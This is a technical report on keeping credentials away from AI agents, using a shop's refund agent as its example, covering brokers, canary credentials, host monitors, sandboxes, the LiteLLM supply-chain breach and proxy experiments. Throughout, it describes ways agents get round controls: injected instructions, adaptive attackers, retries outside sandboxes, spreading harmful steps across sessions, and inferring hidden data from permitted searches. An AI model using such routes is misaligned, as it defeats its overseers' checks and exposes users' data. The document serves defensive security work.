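The broker should record the payment service's reference number for each refund, so the shop can match individual entries. Matching by amount and time could pair the wrong entries, since many customers may get 40 euros back on the same day. Refunds that employees make by hand on the payment service's website also appear in S ∖ B. The shop needs a separate record of those refunds, or staff will get used to ignoring the alerts.

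When the broker mints tokens for agents, its log contains the tokens but not the calls agents made with them. The company then has to check that each call in the service's log used one of those tokens, within its scope and before it expired.

The comparison finds a refund only after the money has gone, and it would not bring back deleted data, but it can prevent further losses. If it runs every hour, the shop can discover a leaked key the same day instead of at the end of the month.

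Hartman also recommends decoys, called canary credentials, which no legitimate task uses. Any access to one raises an alert and ends the agent's session. Hartman advises detecting their use at the service as well as in the vault. A decoy should carry no real authority, so a thief gains nothing from it. Detection at the service reports only attempts to use a decoy. It would have raised no alert in GitGuardian's test, where the agent found planted credentials but declined to use them.

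### Monitoring the edge of the agent's environment

A monitor of declared tool calls may receive the command that starts a script, but not the script's later actions. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places the monitor on the host, outside a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. A script can then affect the outside world only by changing a shared file or sending data over the network, and both must go through the monitor. The same is true of actions caused by a tool or a shell command. FORGE, the monitor inside the agent framework, does not cover the effects of shell commands.

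Kairos checks each outgoing action against a policy. It refuses anything an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as a web address, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to the action's destination. It defers everything else to a second language model or a person, but neither can overrule a refusal by the policy.

The agent can often keep working while an action is deferred. Kairos applies a deferred file change to a temporary copy and answers a deferred request with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, such as the contents of a web page, it has to wait. The delay lets the monitor use later evidence. For example, a change to a project's setup may look harmless until it starts a program that tries to send out a private key.

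| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, undefended | With Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | With Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and the attacker in AutoDojo rewrites its text to get past the defence. These agent models are old. The undefended figures for the last two benchmarks come from the benchmarks' own publications.

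With a strict version of Kairos, which refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, the agent completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and security did not measurably improve. Deferral has drawbacks too. The second model raised token use by 17.7 percent on ordinary tasks and 33.6 percent under attack. During attacks on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1 percent of the user's tasks, compared with 55.5 percent with no defense, because later steps sometimes depended on actions that Kairos had held back. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request.

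These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no real edge to monitor. Hempel and colleagues passed each simulated tool call to the monitor through an adapter, so the results measure how well Kairos decides what to release. Its coverage of scripts follows from its design and holds only if the virtual machine has no other way out.

A monitor at the edge also has less information about what an action means, because it handles file paths and web requests rather than tool names and arguments. The shop could therefore use a rule at the edge to refuse every direct connection to the payment service, and have the broker check the amounts.

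### An acceptance test for the refund agent

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) test their restrictions before each run of a coding agent. They check that forbidden operations fail, try to get around the restrictions, and check that permitted operations still work. If a required test fails, the agent does not start.

The shop can adapt this method. Checks 1 to 5 should run inside the agent's environment with the agent's own permissions. The shop should repeat them from a program started by another program, because the restrictions must apply to both.

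| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 1. Search every file and environment variable the agent can read for credentials | The search finds no usable payment key, only placeholders |
| 2. Request the payment key from the vault under the agent's identity | The vault refuses |
| 3. Connect directly to the payment service | The network refuses the connection |
| 4. Request cloud credentials from the host's metadata service | The request fails and returns no credentials |
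| 5. Request refunds of 40 and 400 euros on test orders through the broker | The first succeeds and appears in both logs; the broker refuses the second, which never reaches the payment service |
| 6. Use the old payment key from a machine that can reach the payment service | The payment service rejects the key |
| 7. Have an employee make a small test refund outside the broker, without adding it to the record of manual refunds | The next log comparison raises an alert for the unmatched entry |
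| 8. Have an employee use a decoy credential in a test session | An alert arrives and the session ends |

A refused connection doesn't show that a route is closed if the payment service is down, so the shop should confirm that the broker can connect at the same time. Check 5 does this with a 40-euro refund. Checks 1 to 4 can run before every session. The full set should run after any change to the network, the broker, the vault or the agent's tools. The checks cover only the routes they test, so the shop should add a check whenever it finds a new route.

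### How much usefulness isolation costs

The objection that strict isolation makes agents much less useful barely applies to the refund agent, which needs only the model and the broker. Coding agents have more reason to be given wide access because they install packages, read documentation and run unfamiliar programs.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how access restrictions affected 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Their strictest policy limited the network to 205 domains that developers commonly use, plus the agent's own provider. It also made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under this policy, the success rates of all 12 agents fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16 to 167 percent.

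Seven of the tasks required something that the policy forbids. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9 percent, and the rest of the policy, including its network and file limits, lowered it by only another 1.8 points. Most of the loss came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy. On the remaining 50, success barely changed. A company can therefore estimate the loss in advance by running known solutions under its policy and seeing which ones fail.

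The study did not measure how much security the policy provides. The policy left all files readable, so an agent could have read a key stored in one of them, and it could still have sent data to any of the 205 domains.

Blocking the network can also change results without a visible error. When Yan and colleagues ran the tests for 500 reference software fixes, 11 got a different verdict with outbound traffic blocked.

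Isolation can also reduce interruptions to an agent's work, because a person no longer has to approve every command. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) reports that agents in the coding tool Cursor stop 40 percent less often when they run in its sandbox. This is the vendor's own figure, and it measures interruptions, not finished work. Cursor's developers also found that agents kept retrying commands the sandbox had blocked. Agents recovered much better once the error message named the restriction, which supports Pappas's argument for explaining refusals.

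### Partial measures on developers' machines

Hartman acknowledges that bypass remains a risk on shared development machines without container isolation, where blocking the network may not be feasible. A developer's own computer has a similar problem because it holds credentials from many jobs and the agent usually runs under the developer's account.

The most useful measure is for production services to reject every credential except the broker's. A key left on a laptop then cannot change production data, whatever the laptop's settings. Developers can use separate keys that work only in a test environment.

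A second measure is to run the whole agent in its own environment. Docker's sandboxes keep credentials on the host and do not load the developer's personal configuration. The project folder is still available inside the sandbox, so developers have to remove any secrets from it.

Sandboxes built into coding tools are easier to adopt but cover less. By default, the code editor Zed now runs its agent's terminal and fetch tools in a sandbox that forbids network requests and writing outside the project. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox also covers any scripts and programs that a command starts.

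Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, however, and Anthropic lists several gaps that a company should close:

- If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is on.
- A command that fails in the sandbox may run again outside it, sometimes without a prompt, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is off.
- Commands can read credential files by default. The `sandbox.credentials` setting can block listed files and variables or, in some cases, replace their secrets with placeholders.

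Administrators can enforce these settings for all developers, but the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it, so a developer who blocks a credential file in the sandbox also needs a permission rule that stops the file-reading tool from opening it.

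## When the component holding the credentials fails or is compromised

Taking credentials away from agents concentrates them in another component. The shop's broker holds one payment key, but a company with 100 agents may end up with a single store of credentials for its code repositories, cloud accounts and customer records. Posta, whose gateway keeps users' tokens in a database, concedes that the design does not eliminate the credentials and creates a high-value target. If that component fails, every agent that depends on it stops working.

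### One store or many copies

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each holding a different key on its own machine, and an intruder has a 1 percent chance of breaking into any given machine in a year. The company should expect to lose an average of one key a year. If it moves all the keys to a broker that is just as easy to break into, the average loss stays the same, but the company now has a 1 percent chance each year of losing all 100 keys at once. The move lowers the average loss only if the broker is harder to break into than an agent's machine. It usually can be, because it doesn't have to run code that agents write.

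The broker has a bigger advantage when agents share a key. If all 100 machines hold a copy of the same payment key, an intruder can steal it by compromising any one of them. The chance of losing the key is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, compared with 1 percent if only the broker holds it.

These figures rest on the assumption that break-ins are independent, but a poisoned software package can reach thousands of machines on the same day, as happened with the LiteLLM gateway in March 2026.

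### The LiteLLM compromise

The attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when building their software. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of the scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain that their build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version and ran all build steps in one shared environment. The scanner could therefore read long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which it did not need.

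On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious releases of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes both releases. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in `proxy_server.py` and ran when an application used that part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added `litellm_init.pth`, a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code ran even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

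Both versions collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, encrypted them and sent them to a look-alike domain. They also installed a background service that downloaded more programs from the attackers. If they found a usable Kubernetes token, they could start privileged containers and spread through the cluster.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and reports more than 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its download count doesn't fit the shorter period. At the average rate PyPI reports, about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 installs across all versions.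 LiteLLM's advice covers both estimates, since it treats any unpinned install until 16:00 that day as suspect.

### How much the attackers took

Hartman uses the incident to motivate the broker design and says the campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Neither figure appears in LiteLLM's notice, one of the two sources Hartman cites for the incident. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives similar numbers for TeamPCP's whole campaign, which also hit Trivy and other software. Unit 42 says TeamPCP "may have" taken that much. It counts 500,000 credentials in one place and 500,000 machines in another, and cites vx-underground, a group that collects malicious software, for the number of machines.

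In a report that Fixed Intel reposted, BleepingComputer described about 500,000 data thefts, many of them duplicates, and said it could not confirm the number. The figure of 500,000 identities therefore has no primary source, and "identities" is probably the wrong unit.

InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes an archive of 433,909 stolen files, totalling 153 GB, and links 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate domains. It attributes the files to machines that ran the malicious LiteLLM versions. But SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) analysed records for 2,188 organisations in what appears to be the same collection, and found that 95 percent of them showed signs of theft before 24 March. So most of this material must have come from the Trivy stage. According to The Hacker News (2026), the totals are not a count of victims, although one company, Mercor,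 has confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it.

### What the case counts against

Hartman is right that concentrating long-lived credentials in one process makes a compromise of that process catastrophic, but the LiteLLM case is weak evidence against central brokers. The malicious code took whatever it could read on each machine, including build servers and laptops that had LiteLLM only because another package required it. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected, because it pins the version of each dependency. A company running its gateway from that image could therefore have kept all the keys stored there, even though developers without a gateway lost the keys the code could read on their laptops.

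The case is mainly evidence against leaving long-lived keys where newly installed software can read them. A broker that stores keys this way has the same weakness as the laptop, and a compromise would expose more credentials.

A later flaw in LiteLLM is better evidence for the concentration objection. According to OSV's *LiteLLM*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, versions from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7 put the key a caller sent straight into a database query. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore alter the query and read the gateway's database without logging in. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw attackers try this about 36 hours after the flaw became public, targeting the tables that held credentials for model providers.

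This attack exploited a flaw in the code that checks callers, and that code had access to the database with the credentials. It required no poisoned package or misled agent.

### Limiting what an intruder gets

Separating the authorization decision from credential delivery, as Hartman proposes, would keep a flaw in the check from exposing the stored keys. The delivery component still handles real credentials, so it needs further protection.

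Envelope encryption protects the stored copies. It relies on a key management service, which encrypts and decrypts data with a master key that it never releases. 1Claw, which makes a vault for secrets, documents the usual procedure. For Alice's GitHub token it would work like this:

1. The token store creates a random data key and encrypts the token with it.
2. The key management service encrypts the data key with the master key.
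3. The store saves the encrypted token and the encrypted data key together, and discards the unencrypted data key.
4. When Alice's agent calls GitHub, the store has the service decrypt the data key, uses it to decrypt the token, and attaches the token to the request.

A thief who copies the database or a backup gets nothing usable, but an intruder who controls the running store can ask the service to decrypt every data key.

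Posta addresses this in the second part of the article on credential injection, published in August 2026. In the design, the store has no standing permission to decrypt anything, and a separate broker must authorize each decryption. The broker needs its own evidence that Alice has made a request, such as her signed login. Otherwise an intruder in the store could request decryption in her name. Even with that evidence, the intruder can read the tokens of anyone whose agent makes a call during the intrusion, because the store has to decrypt those tokens to use them. Posta also found that the extra step creates a scaling problem with the key service's temporary permissions, and published a variant to fix it.

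Authorizing each decryption protects thousands of rarely used tokens much better than it protects the shop's single payment key. The broker decrypts that key for every refund, so an intruder only has to wait for the next one. The shop therefore depends more on keeping intruders out of the delivery component. Hartman recommends running it without shell access and with a restricted outbound network. The network restriction would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from reaching its look-alike domain. It gives less protection to a broker that must reach GitHub, because the malicious Trivy code could upload stolen data to a public GitHub repository when its first upload method failed.

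Short leases limit how long a stolen token is useful. In Hartman's design, each token has a non-renewable lease, so the agent must prove its identity again to get another token. The delivery component can also revoke a lease early if it detects something unusual. But a service that caches authorization decisions may keep accepting the token for a while, so Hartman relies mainly on very short lifetimes.

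Trivy's history shows the danger of relying on people to replace keys. An earlier intruder stole a Trivy credential in late February. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, TeamPCP used the access that remained. A token that expires within minutes stops working even if nobody replaces it, and LiteLLM has since adopted short-lived tokens for publishing to PyPI. The keys behind a broker often can't expire so quickly, though, and the FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use credentials from this campaign long after the theft.

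A company can also run a separate broker for each team or level of trust. If it divides 100 keys equally among five brokers, an intruder who compromises one gets 20 keys. The shop should at least keep its payment key out of any broker that serves experimental agents. When a provider runs brokers for several customers, Hartman also requires a separate policy engine and vault for each customer.

Five brokers offer little protection from a poisoned package if all five install it on the same morning. The company should pin the exact version of each dependency and wait before adopting new releases. PyPI suggests a delay such as three days, which is longer than the LiteLLM exposure lasted by either estimate. The company should exempt security fixes from the delay, because attackers were trying to exploit the database flaw within 36 hours.

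### What should happen when a part is down

A broker that depends on several components will sometimes lose one. Hartman specifies a response to each failure:

| What is down | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Refuse all requests | Nothing can apply the policy |
| Delivery component | Refuse all requests | Nothing can issue credentials |
| Vault | Refuse all requests | The real credentials are out of reach |
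| Audit log | Refuse all requests | There would be no record of who received what |
| Human approval service | Continue automatic approvals and refuse the rest | Low-risk work can go on |
| Identity service | Admit no new agents, but accept existing identities | New agents cannot prove who they are |

If the vault or the delivery component is down, the broker has no credential to give and has to refuse the request. It could still issue credentials without the decision point or the audit log, but then an attacker could bypass the check by overloading the decision point, or hide a theft by disabling the log first.

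When the human approval service is down, the decision point can keep approving low-risk requests without failing open, because it is still running and applying its usual rules to requests that never needed a person. An outage of the identity service stops more agents the longer it lasts, and eventually stops all of them, because by default an agent's identity lasts one hour and the agent cannot renew it.

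Refusing requests also puts pressure on staff. Hartman expects organisations under pressure to create undocumented ways around the broker, and rates this as a high-severity threat. An engineer might put the real key in an agent's configuration during an outage and forget to remove it. The shop would then have a permanent second route to the payment service.

Hartman's alternative is an emergency override. Two people must authorize it together, so one panicking or dishonest employee cannot trigger it alone. The override bypasses the decision point but still writes to the audit log, expires after 30 minutes by default, and requires a review afterward. The delivery component accepts only approvals signed by the decision point, and Hartman's draft does not specify who signs them during an override. A company has to decide this before the first emergency, and protect the emergency signing key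 at least as well as the ordinary one.

### A one-hour outage at the shop

Suppose the shop's decision point goes down for an hour in which the agent would normally request 60 refunds. The broker refuses them all, so customers wait and the shop spends perhaps 30 euros on extra support work.

If the broker let requests through instead, and nothing else checked them, the buyer of the broken lamp would get 40 euros on time, but anyone who persuaded the agent to request 400 euros would get that too. An attacker who obtained 100 such refunds would cost the shop 40,000 euros. Failing open would then save money only if the chance of such an attack during the outage were below 30 ÷ 40,000, or 0.075 percent. The shop can't count on the chance being that low, especially if an attacker can cause the outage.

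The shop can reduce the delay without giving up the check. Hartman's decision point keeps no state between requests, so the shop can run a second copy on another machine. This protects against a hardware fault, but not against a faulty policy update that disables both copies. The shop could therefore also keep a simpler standby that applies one rule: approve refunds of up to 50 euros until they total 1,000 euros, and refuse everything else. The refund server would still check each order. The customer with the lamp gets the money, the 400-euro request waits, and the shop can lose at most 1,000 euros. The standby also needs its own way to block an agent, because an administrator may have withdrawn the agent's access just before the outage.

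The emergency override is a poor choice for this outage because it would remove the 50-euro limit for 30 minutes to save customers a short wait, and two managers would have to authorize it again for the second half of the hour. If a refund is urgent, for example because the shop charged a customer 2,000 euros twice, an employee can make it on the payment service's website and add it to the record of manual refunds.

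Meanwhile, the broker should return an error indicating that refunds are temporarily unavailable, so that the agent doesn't promise money or keep retrying. Once the decision point is working again, the broker should request a new decision on each waiting refund, because an employee may already have paid some of them by hand.

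## What the measurements show, and what a well-placed check still misses

Before building any of these checks, a company needs to know how much they reduce failures compared with instructions in the prompt, and how many legitimate tasks they block. Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda measured both in August 2026. They put a proxy between agents and two simulated business systems. The proxy held the credential and could change both the agents' requests and the responses they received.

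### A ceiling that an agent's policy can only lower

The proxy combines two policies. The person responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. The team that builds an agent can add an agent policy, which can only remove permissions.

Suppose the shop's finance manager writes an owner policy that allows refunds of up to 100 euros, and the support team writes an agent policy with a limit of 50. The agent can refund up to 50 euros. If the support team changes its limit to 500, the agent can refund up to 100. But permissions within the owner policy add up, as they do in AgentCore, so the finance manager can still raise the 100-euro limit by mistake.

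For each call, the proxy works out a plan, Π. The plan determines whether the call goes ahead, stops or waits for an outside decision, how the proxy narrows the request, and which parts of the response the agent receives. Let an exchange be a request together with the part of the response that reaches the agent. If T(Π) is the set of exchanges that the plan allows and T(C) is the set that the credential allows, every exchange t that takes place must satisfy

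t ∈ T(C) ∩ T(Π)

This is the same condition as P ∩ A, except that it also covers responses. A plan could let the agent read an order but not the customer's email address.

Millstone and colleagues prove that adding an agent policy never enlarges the plan. The proof assumes that every call passes through the proxy, that the platform identifies each agent correctly, and that the proxy's description of each tool includes every field the policy needs. The condition applies to one call at a time, so it does not limit what a model can infer by combining several permitted responses.

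### How the experiment worked

The agents had 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira, which tracks engineering work, and ServiceNow. Each of the 17 conditions paired one setup with one model, and each task ran three times in each condition, for 3,621 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

In the three main setups, the agent had no rules about handling data, six written rules in its prompt, or the same six rules plus the proxy. A trial counted as a security failure if the logs showed any of three events:

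- Protected data reached the model.
- An exact protected value appeared in the final answer.
- A forbidden change took effect in the simulated system.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent had done the task. A trial counted as safe and useful if it had no security failure, the agent used the expected tools, and the judge found that the agent had completed the permitted work without disclosing a protected fact.

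### Prompt rules compared with an external check

| | No rules | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

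The prompt rules made the agents reveal less in their answers but hardly changed what they read or did. An agent that followed the rules often fetched the protected data anyway and then left it out of its answer. Revealing less helps if the only danger is what a customer sees, but not if the data must not reach an AI provider or the agent has already made a forbidden refund.

The table weights every trial equally. The main analysis compares the same tasks with and without the proxy and weights each group of similar scenarios equally, because one group has 12 tasks and most have only one. In that analysis, adding the proxy to the prompt rules reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 27.7 to 54.9). Safe and useful completions rose by 21.8 points, or by 19.1 points according to a second judge, GPT-5. The proxy reduced failures in 23 of the 34 groups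 with usable data and made no difference in the other 11.

On 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker who could change its approach after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a security failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 with the proxy.

The proxy also stopped agents from finishing some tasks. The policy was meant to refuse the request on ten tasks and hold it for approval on two. The judge counted a task as fulfilled only if the requested operation was carried out, so no agent behind the proxy could fulfil these twelve. They make up 17 percent of the set and could account for most of the fall in fulfilled tasks. The agents fulfilled 71.7 percent of the 54 tasks where the policy narrowed a request or a response, and 90.0 percent of the five where it changed nothing.

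### Controlling the response as well as the request

Millstone and colleagues also added the proxy's functions one group at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the prompt rules.

| Functions in use | Trials without a security failure | Tasks fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse calls, narrow searches, filter records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also remove protected fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
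| Also mask fields and guard updates | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also mask secrets inside free text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With prompt rules alone, this model avoided a security failure in about 38 percent of trials, so the first group of functions helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from controlling individual fields, because a record the agent is allowed to read can contain a note or password it is not allowed to see. Many gateway and harness checks only approve or refuse requests, so they would have done much worse on these tasks than the full proxy.

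This matters little for the 50-euro limit, since the harm is in the request. It matters more if the shop's agent also looks up customer records. The check then needs to be in a place where it can edit a response before the model reads it, such as a proxy or the MCP server. The last row is not a guarantee either, because masking free text depends on recognising the pattern of each secret.

### Reviewing the output afterwards

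In one setup, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each message that the agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the user, and could replace it. Security failures occurred in 58.6 percent of these trials, compared with 0.0 percent for the same model behind the full proxy. Only 19.7 percent of trials with the reviewer were both safe and useful, compared with 63.0 percent with the proxy.

The reviewer read each message only after the tools had run, so the agent might already have read the protected data or made the forbidden change. For example, the reviewer could have stopped the agent from telling the customer about a 400-euro refund, but not from paying it. It also needed 930 extra model calls and sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. As a result, agents fulfilled 58.7 percent of tasks with the reviewer, compared with 66.2 percent with the proxy.

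Reviewing messages can still help when the message itself is the risk, for example when an agent might promise a refund the shop will not make. Redpanda's proxy does not control what the agent writes in its final answer.

### How far the results apply

Redpanda uses a production version of this design, so the study is a vendor's test of its own approach. Millstone and colleagues have released the code, tasks and transcripts, so others can check the figures.

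The simulated systems were simpler than the real Jira and ServiceNow, and a defect in them affected searches in 116 of the main trials. Excluding those trials changed the estimated reduction in failures only slightly, to 40.5 points. Judging whether a task was fulfilled was less certain than reading the logs, and the two judges agreed in 87.2 percent of cases.

The tasks are also unusual because the policy was supposed to intervene in 66 of the 71, so the study is weak evidence of how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work. It did not measure the delay the proxy adds, but tests of other proxies suggest that such delay is small compared with the time a model takes.

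Developers have since released stronger models than the four tested. A newer model might follow the six rules better, which would narrow the gap between prompt and proxy. It might also be better at guessing what the proxy has hidden.

Most importantly, the study assumes complete mediation without testing it, so the 0.2 percent failure rate does not apply to an agent that can bypass the proxy.

### Why the results do not rank the four placements

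The Redpanda study compares an external check with prompts and with output review. No study published by early December 2026 appears to test the harness, the proxy, the MCP server and the platform on the same tasks with the same policy.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes three positions for an authorization check (inside the application, in a small proxy beside it, or in a central gateway) but tests only the first. It argues that the position does not affect security if every call with side effects passes through the check and the agent cannot change the policy. This is right about the decision to allow or deny a call, but the positions differ mainly in how hard it is to meet those two conditions, so the argument does not show that they are interchangeable.

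*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) compares six positions for authorization checks by judgement instead of measurement. It concludes that a check near the model has more information about the task than one near the resource, but is easier to bypass. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) tests seven gateways experimentally, but it compares how they present tools to the agent.

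*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) comes closest to a comparison. It tested a check on proposed calls, a sandbox with no network access, and a combination in which a program outside the sandbox delivered approved requests. The sandbox alone prevented all the harm the study tested for but blocked legitimate uploads. The combination restored the uploads but let some secrets out with them, because it approved the destination without examining the content. The study is small and uses one locally run model, so it is better evidence that such a gap can occur than of how often it does.

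### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

The loss of useful work varied widely in other tests. *Bounded Agents* (2026) put a check in a tool gateway and ran the AgentDojo benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the gateway refused every action that needed a person's approval, the share of user tasks the agent completed was 13.9 percentage points lower than with no gateway. With simulated human approval, the loss was 8.6 points.

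These averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. With simulated approval, the agent lost 13.0 points on tasks in the chat service Slack and 10.0 on banking, but nothing on travel. The gateway was in the same position each time, so the difference must come from the tasks and the rules written for them.

The loss in task success can also be small. Singh and Srinivasa cite revised results for Progent, a system that checks each call's name and arguments against explicit rules. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.4 to 76.3 percent. FORGE lost about 21 points on the same benchmark but improved results on simulated customer service. In Uppala's test, hiding forbidden tools lowered one small model's success on permitted tasks but raised another's from 77.9 to 82.1 percent.

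These figures come from different models and policies, so we cannot use them to rank the systems. They do suggest that a company should measure the loss on its own tasks. The shop could replay a few hundred past conversations through its policy and count how many legitimate refunds the policy refuses. If it refuses many, changing a rule may help more than moving the check.

### An allowed call that is wrong for the task

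A customer who falsely reports a broken lamp can get a 40-euro refund that satisfies all of the shop's written rules, because the agent, the amount and the order are all acceptable.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. In a second test, *Bounded Agents* inserted the attacker's call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The gateway stopped every attempt to steal data, but 18 of the 609 total attacks succeeded. In 14 of those 18, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. For example, if the user had asked for a calendar entry, the rules also allowed the attacker's entry.

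An agent can put data it is allowed to read into a valid call where that data does not belong. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a customer's profile, a routine task and a note claiming that the tool required personal details. The models often included details in the call that the stated policy did not allow them to send. Stricter privacy instructions made this less common but did not prevent it.

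One remedy is to check the content of a call as well as its destination, but strict rules about content are fragile. When Singh and Srinivasa allowed only a few exact messages, the check blocked the secrets but also rejected the legitimate reports because the agent had written a line break in a different form. A version that accepted both forms let the reports through and still blocked the secrets.

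Another remedy is to track where each argument came from. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a check around MCP tools that can refuse a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read. If the user also named the recipient, the payment can go ahead. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either of the two benchmarks used.

This works against a stranger who plants instructions in a document. It is less effective against the shop's dishonest customer, who is the user and supplies the order number and the story. The shop can ask for a photograph or limit refunds per customer.

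### Harmful sequences of allowed calls

A check that examines each call separately can miss a harmful sequence of permitted calls. FORGE looks for such sequences in its graph of past events, while *Bounded Agents* uses a list of actions that must not occur together in one session. For example, if the agent has read private data, the gateway blocks it from sending anything outside the company. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, a complete list reduced successful data theft from 100 percent to zero. Leaving one pair of actions off the list raised it to 39.9 percent.

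Saltzer and Schroeder warned against lists of forbidden actions for this reason. The list needs sequences of three or more steps as well as pairs, because an agent might read private data, copy it into a shared document and then send the document to a colleague's account. The gateway keeps a separate history for each session, so an attacker can avoid the rule by spreading the steps over two sessions.

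Permissions that run out after use can limit repetition, but they are easy to get wrong. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, show how widening a permission can both block legitimate work and allow something new. Adapted to the shop, their example starts with an agent that has two permissions, which the check tries in order:

1. One refund for a chair
2. One refund for a lamp

The agent can refund the lamp and then the chair. If a colleague changes the first permission to cover either item, a refund for the lamp uses up that permission, and the chair's refund then fails. The second permission, which covers only the lamp, is still available, so the agent can refund the lamp again.

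Shivakumar and colleagues built software that checks whether a change of this kind preserves the workflows that worked before. In 51 test changes, it approved all 21 that preserved them and none of the 30 that did not. But a change that preserves old workflows can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two keeps the old workflows working but also allows a second email.

### What an agent can infer from permitted results

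Removing a value from a response does not stop a model from working it out. In four of the 1,065 Redpanda trials with the full proxy, the answer contained an exact email address the agent had never received. The agent had combined a person's visible name with the company's usual address format. In some cases it did so while explaining why it would not disclose the address.

In another trial, the agent used search results to learn about hidden email addresses. The proxy removed the email field from the records, but the agent could still search by it and count the matches. A search for "@partner" found two records, and searches for "yara" and "singh" found one each. The logs recorded no security failure, because no protected value had passed through the proxy. Researchers showed in the 1970s that statistical databases had the same problem, since a series of permitted counts could reveal facts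 about one person.

The proxy could forbid searches on hidden fields, but the policy itself may need such a search to select the records an agent is allowed to read, so the proxy would have to distinguish the policy's search conditions from the agent's. Millstone and colleagues also suggest rounding the counts, withholding results for very small groups, or limiting the number of searches. They tested none of these. For the shop, the simplest protection is to replace the refund agent's general search with a tool that returns only the current customer's orders.

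Inference is harder to control when the facts come from several tools. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that can read a calendar, locations, emails and contacts. Even if each tool has a correct policy, the assistant could deduce a relationship that appears in none of those sources. Proposals include labelling data by its source and limiting how much an agent may combine, but they are not yet settled practice.

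Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that an agent may also learn from a refusal that a protected record exists, then pass that fact on in a later, permitted call.
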